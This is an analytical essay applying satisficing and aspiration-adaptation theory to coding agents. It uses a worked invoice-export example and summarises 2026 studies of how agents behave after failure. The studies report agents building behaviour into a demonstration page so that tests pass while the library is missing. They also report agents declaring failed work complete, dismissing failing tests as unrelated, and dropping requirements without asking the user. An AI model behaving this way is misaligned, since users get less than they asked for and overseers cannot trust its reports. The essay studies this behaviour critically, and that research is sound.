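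In some cases, satisficing and optimizing produce the same behavior. When the distribution is known, the cost is constant and earlier offers are still available, the optimal strategy is itself an aspiration level, as Radner notes, so a shopper who always buys below 789 is both satisficing and optimizing. With no limit on the number of stores, the optimal shopper pays an average total of 789. A shopper who chooses 800 because it is a round number pays less than one unit more on average, and one who chooses 850 pays about 11 more. Likewise, a habit of giving up after six failures produces the same record as the full calculation, as long as the costs, values and probabilities stay as they were in the learning example.

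## What the theory predicts for coding agents

Applying Simon's and Selten's models to a coding agent first requires defining the goals, scales and feasibility checks in a programming task. These definitions, the worked example and all the predictions below are derived from the theory, and no study has tested them on coding agents.

### Goals, scales and noisy checks

Suppose a small firm keeps its invoices in its own program, and a user asks a coding agent to add an export function. The function must produce three file formats (a plain table, a spreadsheet and a PDF) and export 10,000 invoices to all of them within two seconds. The project's 40 existing tests must still pass, and the agent must not edit the test files.

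Each requirement becomes a goal variable, and the number of patches the agent spends can be a fifth.

| Goal variable | Starting target | Lower targets on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| File formats delivered | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Time for 10,000 invoices | 2 seconds | 5, 10, 30 seconds |
| Existing tests passed | 40 | 38, 35, 30 |
| Test files unchanged | yes | no |
| Patches spent | at most 12 | at most 20, at most 40 |

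For time and patches, a larger number means a lower standard. The user's request sets the first four starting targets. These are also the top of their scales, because the agent has no reason to aim for more than the user asked for, such as a fourth format. The patch limit would come from the agent or whoever runs it. The lower targets are invented for this example. A real agent might relax its time target from two seconds to three, or remove the time limit entirely, and the theory doesn't predict which.

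What Selten calls a plan is here a version of the code, so an aspiration level is feasible if the agent could write some version that meets every target at once. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Requirements Interact*, define a coding task in nearly the same way. Each specification *s*ᵢ has the value 1 if a patch Δ meets it and 0 otherwise, and the valid patches are

{Δ : *s*ᵢ(Δ) = 1 for every *i*}.

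This is Simon's test for a satisfactory outcome, with only two values on each scale.

Selten's participants received reliable answers, but a coding agent has only the results of running tests on one patch. A failed run shows at most that this patch is inadequate, and it doesn't show even that if the tests are faulty. Cai and colleagues had a model write tasks together with their tests, and an automated review found mismatches between the two in 2,267 of 3,067 candidate tasks. The tests could accept a wrong solution in about 60% of the candidates and reject a valid one in about 23%, and some had both faults. These tests were new, unrepaired and written for deliberately complicated tasks, so the rates may be much lower in an established project.

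If the tests wrongly accept a patch, the agent stops and the user gets less than they asked for, even though the agent hasn't lowered its standard.

If the tests wrongly reject a valid patch, a feasible level can look infeasible. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose each patch has a 30% chance of meeting the requirements, and a tenth of the valid patches fail by accident, for example because a network connection drops. Then each patch has a 27% chance of passing, and an agent that gives up after three failures abandons a feasible level 39% of the time instead of 34%. But if a test passes only one particular implementation, it may reject every valid patch the agent thinks of, in which case further attempts won't help.

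Some goals have no test. The 40 existing tests predate the export function, so none of them times an export or opens a PDF. The agent has to write its own checks for these goals or read the code to judge whether they are met.

### One task from first patch to final report

Suppose the agent's aspiration level lists the number of formats, the time in seconds, the tests passed and whether the test files are unchanged. The agent treats an aspiration level as infeasible after three failed patches. Its retreat variable is speed until the time limit reaches five seconds, then the number of formats. The number of formats also comes first in its urgency order. Every patch passes all 40 tests and leaves the test files unchanged, so the results below show only formats and time.

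| Patch | Aspiration level | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 19 s | try again |
| 2 | (3, 2 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 14 s | try again |
| 3 | (3, 2 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 12 s | relax the time limit to 5 s |
| 4 | (3, 5 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 13 s | try again |
| 5 | (3, 5 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 12 s | try again |
| 6 | (3, 5 s, 40, yes) | 3 formats, 12 s | give up the PDF |
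| 7 | (2, 5 s, 40, yes) | 2 formats, 4 s | tighten the time limit to 2 s |
| 8 | (2, 2 s, 40, yes) | 2 formats, 2.6 s | try again |
| 9 | (2, 2 s, 40, yes) | 2 formats, 1.8 s | stop and report |

Patch 7 is the first to meet the agent's current standard. An agent like Simon's satisficer would submit it, but an agent following Selten's procedure then tries to raise a target. The number of formats is the most urgent target, but an attempt at three formats within five seconds has already failed, so the agent turns to speed and gets back to the original two seconds. After patch 9 it has nothing left to raise, because three formats within two seconds has failed too and the other targets are at the top of their scales.

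In the transcript, the agent relaxes its speed goal after patch 3 and its format goal after patch 6. Only the second change is visible in the finished code, which lacks PDF support.

In its final report, the agent might write that the PDF export is missing because it was too slow, or it might describe only the two working formats. Both reports fit the theory because it covers what a decision maker aims for and has no variable for what it tells others.

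### When the agent relaxes

The limit of three failed patches is an addition to Selten's theory, which gives no such number. Simon's model, as Artinger and colleagues summarize it, has a similar rule. If no option meets the aspiration level within a fixed period, the decision maker changes the level by a set amount and searches again. For a coding agent, the period can be measured in patches.

The proportional rule gives a different path. Suppose that after each failure the time limit moves 30% of the way towards the best time so far. It goes from 2 seconds to 7.1 after the first patch, 9.2 after the second and 10.0 after the third. If the agent acts only when the limit reaches the next value on its scale, it relaxes to 5 seconds after one failure and to 10 seconds after three. It then stays at 10, because the limit approaches 12 seconds, the best time the agent has achieved, and the next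 value on the scale is 30.

The two rules differ more clearly when patches narrowly miss the limit. Suppose every patch takes 3 seconds. The agent with the fixed count relaxes its limit to 5 seconds after the third failure, as before, and can submit a version it already has. Under the proportional rule, the limit never rises above 3 seconds, so the agent never takes the step to 5.

An agent may also treat the number of patches as a goal. If it can relax its patch limit more readily than anything the user asked for, the number of patches is its retreat variable, and it keeps working. If it holds to the limit, it will face pressure to relax another goal as it nears that limit. People sometimes decide when to stop by effort alone. In a study that Artinger and colleagues describe, a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income best predicted when the vast majority of taxi drivers ended their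 shifts.

| Change to the task | Fixed count of failures | Proportional rule | Patch limit as a firm goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches miss by 1 second instead of 10 | no effect | later, or never | no effect |
| The agent may spend 20 patches instead of 12 | no effect | no effect | later |

Partial progress should delay relaxation if the agent uses its results to judge what is feasible. Export times of 19, 14 and 12 seconds suggest that two seconds might be possible, whereas 12, 12 and 12 suggest that it isn't. A plain count of failures doesn't reflect this difference, but the rule could be changed to restart the count whenever a patch improves on the best result so far. In the first example, the count would restart at patches 2 and 3, and the agent would relax the time limit after patch 6 instead of patch 3.

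Untried alternatives should also delay the point at which the agent relaxes a requirement. Artinger and colleagues report research on firms in which a firm first searches close to what it already does, then more widely, and adapts its aspiration level only if the wider search fails. By analogy, the agent would first adjust its PDF code, then perhaps switch to another PDF library, and only then relax a requirement. An agent whose messages name a second library that it hasn't tried should keep the requirement longer than one that has run out of ideas. The theory can't predict which library the agent tries first.

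If agents relaxed their goals as often after no failed patches as after several, this would contradict every version of the prediction. If they relaxed them equally early whether or not they were making progress, or whether or not they had an obvious alternative, this would contradict the assumption that they are judging feasibility, and a rule that only counts failures would fit better. These tests would not rule out that the agents are optimizing, since progress and good alternatives also give an optimizer reason to continue.

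The number of failures probably differs from model to model. Cai and colleagues counted edit-test loops, in which a model edits the code and then gets a test result. Two Xiaomi models averaged 3.5 and 3.0 loops per task. After further training on tasks with many connected requirements, the averages rose to 4.3 and 4.9. This doesn't necessarily mean the models tolerate more failures, because they may use the extra loops to work through more of the requirements. But if an agent's limit is around three failures, many runs of this length would end before the agent could relax its goals twice.

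### Which requirement gives way

Selten's theory predicts that the agent lowers one target at a time. An agent that gave up the PDF and relaxed the time limit between one patch and the next would contradict this. With four requirements, there are 15 ways to lower one or more of them by a step, and 4 of these lower exactly one. An agent choosing among them at random would therefore make a single concession 27% of the time. With ten requirements, close to the average in the test tasks that Cai and colleagues built, it would do so only 1% of the time. The 1% figure overstates how bold the prediction is, because few agents would drop nine requirements at once under any theory.

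The theory doesn't predict which requirement the agent will relax. In the example, the agent ended with an export that supported two formats and took 1.8 seconds, because the number of formats became the retreat variable after patch 6. If speed had remained the retreat variable, the agent would have relaxed the time limit to 10 seconds after patch 6 and, if three more patches failed, to 30 seconds. The version from patch 3 would then have been acceptable, and after the same nine patches the user would have had all three formats with a 12-second export.

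To predict which of these happens, an observer must use some tasks to estimate an agent's order of retreat, then apply that order to other tasks of the same kind. The theory predicts that the order is stable, so an agent that relaxed speed before formats in the invoice program would do the same in a similar program. If the order were no more consistent across tasks than chance, knowing an agent's retreat variable on one task would not help predict what it relaxes on another.

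We can guess the order in advance in at least two ways. One comes from Artinger and colleagues, who describe Selten's procedure more narrowly than Selten does. In their version, when an option misses the target for some attribute, the decision maker lowers that target. On this reading, the agent in the example should keep lowering its speed target and keep the PDF, since every failed patch missed only the time limit.

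The other guess is that an agent relaxes whichever requirement takes the least work to relax, as the sellers studied by Berninghaus and colleagues may have done. For a coding agent, that may be a requirement no test covers, because relaxing it produces no error message. This guess also favours relaxing speed, but the prediction changes if the project automatically checks export time but not the PDF.

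Connections between requirements also matter. Cai and colleagues call specifications additive if the agent can settle each one separately, and interdependent if a choice made for one restricts the choices for another. Speed and formats are interdependent in the example because producing a PDF takes time. Suppose the user had instead asked for three export formats and, separately, a faster search page. If the search page can't reach its target, dropping a format won't make it faster. An agent whose retreat variable was formats would still drop all three before relaxing the search page's target. Selten's procedure would then restore the formats one by one, but an agent that stopped at the first feasible level would deliver a slow search page and no export function.

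In additive tasks, the better guess is that the agent will lower the target its patch missed. The order in which the agent lowers its targets is informative mainly in interdependent tasks.

### How far the standard falls

After each retreat, the agent's aspiration level should be one scale step lower, and the agent should test it with a new patch unless an earlier version already meets it. If the next step after 2 seconds on the time scale had been 15, the agent could have submitted the version from patch 3 immediately. If an agent instead kept working on three formats with a satisfactory version already saved, it would be either trying to raise a target or still holding to the old standard.

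An agent that skipped values it hadn't tried would contradict the prediction. For example, it might fail three times to meet a two-second target and then ignore speed altogether, without trying 5, 10 or 30 seconds. But a defender of the theory could reply that this agent's scale had only two values, "within two seconds" and "any time at all". To answer this objection, researchers would need to establish the scale beforehand, for instance from the intermediate targets that the same agent mentions in other tasks.

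Simon's and Selten's models predict different behavior after patch 7. If the agent submits the four-second version without trying for two seconds, Simon's model fits and Selten's is wrong. If the agent goes back to the two-second limit, Selten's model fits better. Both models would be wrong if the agent met all the original requirements and then kept making the export faster, unless the user had asked for the fastest possible export.

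Checking a satisfactory version is different from trying to improve it. Artinger and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study of people choosing between brands of instant noodles. When participants had found one that met all their aspiration levels, they looked up some more information about it before they stopped. A coding agent that reruns the 40 tests after patch 7 may also be confirming its result. Only a patch or a stated plan aimed at a higher target counts as an attempt to restore an earlier aspiration level.

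Restoration also uses up patches, two of them in the example. An agent with a firm limit of seven patches would have to submit the four-second version, so stopping there is evidence against Selten's procedure only if the agent had patches left.

### A lowered level in the next task

Suppose the user accepts the export function and, in the same session, asks for a second one that exports purchase orders and has the same four requirements. An agent that carries over its aspiration level, as Selten's procedure allows, would start at (2, 2 s, 40, yes) and write only the plain table and the spreadsheet.

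The second transcript would contain no relaxation as defined earlier, because the agent never tried to meet the PDF requirement in that task. The agent would appear to have misread the request. An observer would also have to read the first transcript to see where the low standard came from.

Under Selten's procedure, the loss could be temporary. The goal of three formats within two seconds has failed for invoices but not for purchase orders. Once the two-format version works, the agent should try to add the PDF, and it will succeed if purchase orders are short and quick to draw. It would then have built the reduced version before the full one, reversing the order of the first task. An agent that stops at the first satisfactory version would never find out that the PDF had become possible.

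A language model reads the text of the earlier task as long as the surrounding program keeps it in the session. A new session starts without that text, so the theory predicts that the agent will start with a lower standard for the same purchase-order request in the old session than in a new one. If the agent starts from the full list of requirements in both, the lower standard has not carried over.

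An optimizer might also leave out the PDF, because it learned from the invoices that the PDF library is slow. A second task where the earlier obstacle plainly doesn't apply, such as exporting a single one-page order, would be a better test. Even people may not carry a lowered standard over to such a task, since thresholds in the job-search experiment by Brown and colleagues recovered almost completely between searches.

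### When the tests stay at their maximum

An agent games its tests if it gets them to pass without delivering what they are supposed to check. The simplest way is to edit the tests. Suppose a patch breaks 3 of the 40 existing tests and the agent rewrites those three so that they pass. The theory can describe this as a retreat from "yes" to "no" on the goal of leaving the test files unchanged. The agent has also retreated from 40 to 37 on the number of original tests that pass, but it can still report 40 passing tests. The theory assumes that a goal variable means the same thing throughout, so an observer has to count the original tests to detect this second retreat.

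The agent can also pass the tests in an unintended way without changing them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programs can use. The agent ran nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A suite of 222 tests compared the rebuilt table's behaviour with the original's. Because this behaviour shows only on a working page, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests itself but saw only their names and results.

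In the six runs without access to the tests, the agent built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, it passed 221 or 222 in all but one run. But in 7 of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run where the page used the library, switching it off made 12 of the 29 fail.

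Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test". They don't regard it as cheating, because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them all.

Their results can be described with two goal variables, the number of tests passed and the number of the four audited parts that were in the library and in use. The request amounts to (222, 4). The worst run ended at (221, 0), with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. This looks like a retreat in which the agent lowered its aspiration for the library but not for the tests.

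Three things count against that description. First, the agent with Claude reached the level (222, 4) in four runs, so the level was feasible for that agent and it had no need to retreat. The agent with GPT-5.5 never reached it, however, and either agent could have wrongly judged it infeasible. Second, Selten's procedure predicts an attempt at restoration. In several runs the library already contained code for sorting or selecting rows, which the agent could have tried to connect to the page, but it finished with that code unused. Third, a retreat has to follow failure, and the final scores and the library audit don't show whether the agent had tried to use the library and failed.

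Alternatively, the library may never have been among the agent's goals, just as some participants in Selten's monopoly experiment left out goals that mattered for long-run profit. An agent that tracks only the test score can reach 222, meet its aspiration level and stop. In one run, the agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests), and the run ended with three of the library's four parts missing. The statement looks more like a choice of goal than a concession.

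The theory can describe what an agent with that goal does next, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the goal. Selten could say which goals would have been adequate for his monopoly because he knew what determined its profits, but he had no rule for predicting which goals a participant would select.

Training could be part of the explanation. If a model is rewarded whenever its patch passes the tests, and some tests accept incomplete solutions, it can save work by skipping requirements those tests don't cover, without losing any reward. A model trained this way might learn to skip untested requirements from the start, without the repeated failures that aspiration adaptation requires. If this conjecture is right, test gaming, unlike relaxation, should depend on which requirements the tests cover and much less on how many patches have failed.

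### Four kinds of agent compared

An agent may also have lost track of the request, perhaps because the surrounding program replaced a long record with a summary that leaves out the time limit. The table compares the theory's predictions with those for an agent that has lost track of the request, an optimizer, and an agent that games its tests.

| | Aspiration adaptation predicts | An observation against it | Optimizer | Agent that games its tests | Agent that has lost track |
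|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it give way? | after several failed patches | equally often without failures | when another patch isn't worth its cost | when passing the tests is easier than doing the task | after the request drops out of view |
| Do progress and untried ideas delay this? | yes | no delay from either | yes | little | no |
| How many requirements at once? | one | two or more in one step | any number | any that the tests don't cover | any that have dropped out of view |
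| Which one? | same order in similar tasks | order no more stable than chance | the least valuable that helps | whatever the tests don't cover | whatever the record no longer mentions |
| How far? | one step, then a new check | a jump over untried values | straight to the best compromise it knows to be achievable | as far as the tests permit | the whole requirement |
| What follows the first satisfactory version? | Selten: restores what it can; Simon: stops | Selten: stops with patches to spare; Simon: tries for more | continues while it is worth the cost | stops once the tests pass | stops, unless a reminder comes |
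| Where does the next task start? | at the lowered level | at the full request | at the full request, unless it learned something relevant | wherever that task's tests put it | at the full request |

The size and number of an agent's concessions help distinguish aspiration adaptation from optimization, as does its behavior on a new task to which its earlier failures don't apply. The timing of a concession helps little. An agent that has lost track of a requirement should be easy to recognize, because repeating the requirement should make the agent try to meet it again. A reminder should have less effect on an agent that has relaxed the requirement, since that agent already knows about it.

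### Where the theory fits badly

Many software requirements are either met or not met. For example, an agent either keeps the public interface or breaks it. Lowering such a target by one step means abandoning the requirement, so the theory's prediction of small concessions does not apply. Only its predictions about timing, order and restoration still apply.

Creating steps by counting treats requirements as interchangeable. For example, an agent with ten yes-or-no requirements could aim to meet all ten, then nine, then eight. Artinger and colleagues use the term "tallying" for a rule that accepts an option if it meets any *k* of *n* targets. Selten's decision maker instead insists on every target at its current level and knows which one it has lowered. An agent that accepts "any 38 of the 40 tests" is tallying within one goal variable, which may be a poor standard if one of the two failing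 tests checks that the firm's invoices aren't deleted.

The agent also has no authority to lower the user's requirements. In Selten's comparison, the user is top management and the agent is a department. The department's job is to report that three formats in two seconds can't be done, and management decides whether to give up the PDF or wait longer. An agent that relaxes the requirement on its own is also making management's decision. Simon's model raises a similar difficulty, because Simon allowed the list of targets to represent the members of a group. An outcome must then satisfy every member, and one member can't make it satisfactory to another by lowering that person's target.

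A coding agent can therefore stop and ask the user, an option that Selten's procedure doesn't contain. An agent that reports the conflict after patch 3 and leaves the decision to the user hasn't relaxed anything. If agents usually did this, the theory would be a better description of how users revise their requests than of how agents behave.

Finally, a trained model may have no stored target. In Selten's theory, a firm's aspiration level stays the same until the firm changes it. A language model's working standard might be only an effect of the text it has read so far, formed anew at every step. The agent could relax the time limit after patch 3, reread the request, and return to two seconds although nothing had succeeded in between. Selten's procedure rules this out, because a target can go up only from a feasible level. If this happened often, it would suggest that the "aspiration level"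 only describes the agent's latest behaviour and has no lasting influence on what the agent does next.

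## What coding agents have been seen to do after failure

None of the eight studies described here records when an agent relaxes a requirement or which requirement it relaxes first, so the theory's main predictions about timing and order are still untested. The studies, all from 2026, measure related things, such as whether an agent edits its code again after a failed test, how much of its budget is left when it stops, and how well it does on the next request. Six study coding agents, and two study agents that use tools for other work.

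### Trying again after a failed test

The theory predicts that an agent makes several attempts before it relaxes a requirement. Cai and colleagues measured something close to this for the two Xiaomi models they trained. They calculated how often, after test output explicitly reported a failure, the agent later edited a file and ran a test again. Averaged over tasks, the rate rose from 77.1% before training to 86.0% after it for MiMo-V2.5, and from 77.7% to 87.1% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash-SFT.

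Such increases compound over repeated failures. If an agent had the same 77.1% chance of continuing after every failure, it would continue past five failures in a row 27% of the time. With an 86.0% chance, it would do so 47% of the time.

The average rate at which agents continue after failure can't show whether they count their failures. An agent that counts, always trying again after its first three failures and stopping after the fourth, continues after 75% of its failures. So does an agent that doesn't count but has a 25% chance of stopping after each failure. Telling them apart would require separate rates for the first failure, the second, and so on.

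The measure also counts edits to test files, so an agent that rewrites a failing test and runs it again is recorded as having kept trying, even though it has relaxed a requirement.

For MiMo-V2.6-Flash-SFT, the extra attempts came late in the run. The share of runs with at least two rounds of editing and testing rose from 69.0% to 78.3%, but the share that reached two rounds within the first 40 turns fell from 47.7% to 45.7%. This suggests that training can change how long an agent keeps working, so a failure count estimated for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

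### Running the same test again

Agents also repeat tests without changing the code. Hu and colleagues found such repeats in 49.67% to 83.00% of 300 bug-fixing tasks, depending on the agent and model. The open-source Mini-SWE-Agent with the model MiniMax-M3 averaged 5.29 repeats per task, more than twice as many as any other combination.

They describe three common causes. The agent may not know how to start the project's tests, as in the Django run. It may need to see output again because it lost part of it, for example when the output was cut short. Or it may have stalled, repeating the same diagnosis and tests although it already had enough information to act.

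An agent that lost the output of a check has a reason to repeat it, unlike Selten's decision maker, whose first answer is reliable. A stalled agent neither looks for new options nor accepts less, the two responses Simon expected after failure. A stall might come just before a relaxation, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often it did.

Some of this repetition seems to have been useless, which is another reason to count failures by patch. Hu and colleagues gave the agents seven general instructions, which included rerunning tests only when the code or the evidence had changed and breaking out of unproductive loops. For Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeats fell by 39% on 200 further tasks, while the share of tasks solved stayed almost the same. But on a separate set of 100 tasks, Claude Code repeated tests 46% more often with the instructions than without them.

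### Stopping with time left

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, studied agents that receive a series of large requests. Each of the 69 tasks contains 5 to 15 requests on the same code. One task asks for an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then for upgrades to support each later version of the language. The agent has two to four hours per request, and the researchers grade the result largely with tests the agent can't see. Nine models attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met every request in a task in 18.5% of its runs.

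Agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed request left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Zeng and colleagues also classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it reported failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It cited the time limit in only 3%.

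The 26% come closest to open relaxation. Their stopping would fit an agent that treats its own effort as a goal and sets a much lower limit on it than the researchers did. But an optimizer would also stop if it expected further attempts to fail, and some of these agents may have presented the work as unfinished, which isn't relaxation. The classification doesn't separate these cases or record how many attempts the agents made before stopping.

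Most of the 52% probably have a different explanation. Agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed, and those tests could reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the request. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every visible test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Two of the visible tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. The agent had met its own working standard, which was below the stated requirement from the beginning.

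Session lengths also suggest that few failing agents struggled for long. For the same model and request, failing sessions lasted about as long as passing ones, with a median ratio of 1.05. They should have been longer if agents usually failed several more times before giving up a requirement. This evidence is weak, because passing sessions can also contain many failures.

A few cases resemble relaxation, in that the agent accepted its work despite evidence that it fell short. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation specifies 0. The agent accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable. However, Zeng and colleagues don't describe a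 series of failed attempts before either decision, so these cases don't show standards falling in the way the theory predicts.

Models also differed in how often they disclosed gaps in their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68% of its failed requests and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, compared with at most 37% for the other models. A researcher who looked for relaxations only in final reports would find the most in the agents that disclose their shortcomings most often.

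### Explaining a failed test away

An agent can also stop after a failed test by deciding that the failure doesn't count. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over 2 to 10 stages. Each agent kept the same session and code throughout a task. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never learned the results.

In 367 stages, the agent's last test run failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321.

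Suppose the agent in the invoice example can't get the last of the 40 tests to pass and decides that the test was already broken. It has stopped counting that test without openly lowering its target to 39. This resembles what some of the Jena sellers did when they predicted a less aggressive rival instead of lowering their profit target. Selten's procedure doesn't allow for this, because his decision maker doesn't choose what to believe about feasibility.

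These agents may often have been right to dismiss the failures. Stages that ended on a failed test still passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing test. Dismissing a failure is therefore a relaxation only if the agent had reason to think it had caused the failure.

### Searching on after useless results

The most precise evidence about when agents give up comes from question answering. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that the researchers could make fail. A failed search usually returned a paragraph about something else. Each agent had eight actions to find an answer. The researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the agent to assess each result, so that asking didn't affect the run.

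Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded recognized the failures, calling at least 97% of a failing tool's results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them then. When the surrounding program forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

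A decision maker that counts failures should be more likely to stop after a longer run of them. This is hard to test because an agent that stops late will have seen more failures whatever its reason for stopping, so Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step. They took the probability of answering when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The difference is positive if agents respond to the current run of failures, zero if they go by the number of steps, and negative if they answer mainly because they found something useful earlier.

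| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a rule to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
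| A program that forces an answer after five useless results | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Only the last row, where the program makes the decision, is clearly positive for every model. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer from memory, but often too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before it had seen any real result.

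The stated budget made the three smaller models answer, mostly on their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and gained nothing from the extra searches. This contradicts the idea that they stop after a fixed number of failures, but it is what the theory predicts for an agent whose only firm goal is a limit on effort. An optimizer would also wait for the deadline if searches carried no penalty, but the smaller models still waited when each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

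Agents also differed in how readily they widened their search. When Zhang and colleagues added a second search tool that worked but was slower and more expensive, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B, which was repetitive but not persistent in Simon's sense, had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action.

These results may not carry over to coding agents. Four of the seven models are fairly small by current standards, and the most capable one, Claude Sonnet 5, became somewhat more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. The coding agents studied by Zeng and colleagues also did nearly the opposite, stopping with most of their time left. They may have stopped because they had something to hand in. A coding agent meets its working standard when its program passes its own tests, but a question-answering agent with no supporting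 evidence has not met its standard. The question-answering agents could have lowered their demand for evidence, but they mostly kept it until they ran out of actions.

### Which part of the request goes missing

The theory predicts that an agent gives up requirements in a stable order. There is a hint of such an order in the data-table runs of Ma and colleagues. Of the seven runs that at least partly bypassed the library, one left out only row selection, five left out row selection, sorting and column resizing, and one left out those three and grid navigation.

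An agent that always gave up selection first and navigation last would produce this pattern. But all seven runs attempted the same task, so the order may not hold for another program. Ma and colleagues suggest that the structure of the original code may explain the difference, since its navigation feature works differently from its selection and sorting features. The finished code also doesn't show the order in which the agent made these choices.

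Other details suggest that the agents adopted a different goal at the start. Before writing any code, one Claude agent planned to match the test names exactly, although it later built a working library. Without access to the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run and included the file needed to publish the library. It did neither in any of the six runs with access, even the four where the library was intact. Failures would probably have varied from run to run, so they don't easily explain why Claude left out these files in all six.

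The wording of the instructions may also matter. In half of the runs with access, the instructions warned that the tests were only a development aid. Claude kept the library intact in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 did so in one run with the warning and in none without it. These numbers are very small, and Ma and colleagues changed other guidance at the same time. The one GPT-5.5 run that kept the library intact never ran the tests, and its library passed only 161 of the 222.

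An agent that fails to meet a requirement hasn't always given up on it. Cai and colleagues examined unsuccessful patches and found that many contained code written for the requirement they violated. In one, the agent had to add signatures to stored transactions while keeping copies of the stored data independent. It wrote code for both requirements, but the copies still shared the same transaction objects, so a signature added to one copy also appeared in the original. The agent tried to do everything the user had asked for but overlooked a conflict. An observer who saw only the failed test could wrongly conclude that the agent had relaxed a requirement.

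### Does failure lower the standard for the next request?

If a lowered aspiration level carries over, an agent should do worse on the request that follows a failure. In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages after a passed stage, but in only 22.6% after a failed one. The agents' own tests were also less reliable after a failure. When a stage ended with the agent's tests passing, it still failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 75.5% of the time if it had failed.

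Inherited defects are a simpler explanation. Each stage builds on the agent's earlier code, so an error in the first stage can make the second fail even if the agent hasn't lowered its standard. Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to such errors, and 47.1% entirely. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, so it had no reason to lower its standard. Its effort did not fall either. Nine of the ten agents typically made more tool calls when the previous stage had failed, with medians 4% to 18% above those for stages that followed a success. Testing took up nearly the same proportion of the calls either way.

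*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides a better test of the two explanations, although they designed the study for another purpose. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects and gave them to ten models. Every request started a new conversation, so the agent had the earlier code but no memory of having written it. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains.

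A new conversation should remove any lowered standard that exists only in the text of the session, but it leaves defects in the code. The drop after a failure remained in new conversations. A request's own tests failed 18 percentage points more often, on average, when the request followed a mistake that nobody had pointed out than when it followed code that had passed. Part of this difference arose because harder requests tend to come together. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the human developers' code at the same stage.

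Poor coding style doesn't seem to be the cause either. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, models scored on average only one point lower on their own code than on human code. Cuadron and Gupta also restarted an agent on the same faulty code without telling it about the fault, but this didn't help.

Inherited defects explain most of the decline without any change in the agent's standard, and the difference between 28.7% and 75.5% is at best very weak support for the theory. This evidence doesn't rule out carry-over, because an agent might pass a lowered standard to a new conversation through the code, for example in a comment or a test that accepts less than the original request.

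### Telling an agent that it has failed

The agents in these chains usually didn't know that they had failed, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they respond to failure. In a further experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents after a failed request that verification had failed, without giving details, and gave them one chance to repair their work. Depending on the model, agents then repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% by the next request without the message. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

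Repairs sometimes broke code that had been working. The share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Selten's decision maker never lowers one target in order to raise another, so deliberately sacrificing one test to pass another would contradict his procedure. But the agents may have broken the working code by accident, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

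Cuadron and Gupta tested GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 by repeating the message after each failed repair, for up to eight rounds. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to repeated failure on a single coding request. The agents repaired 30% of their mistakes in the first round and 54% to 59% by the eighth, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points.

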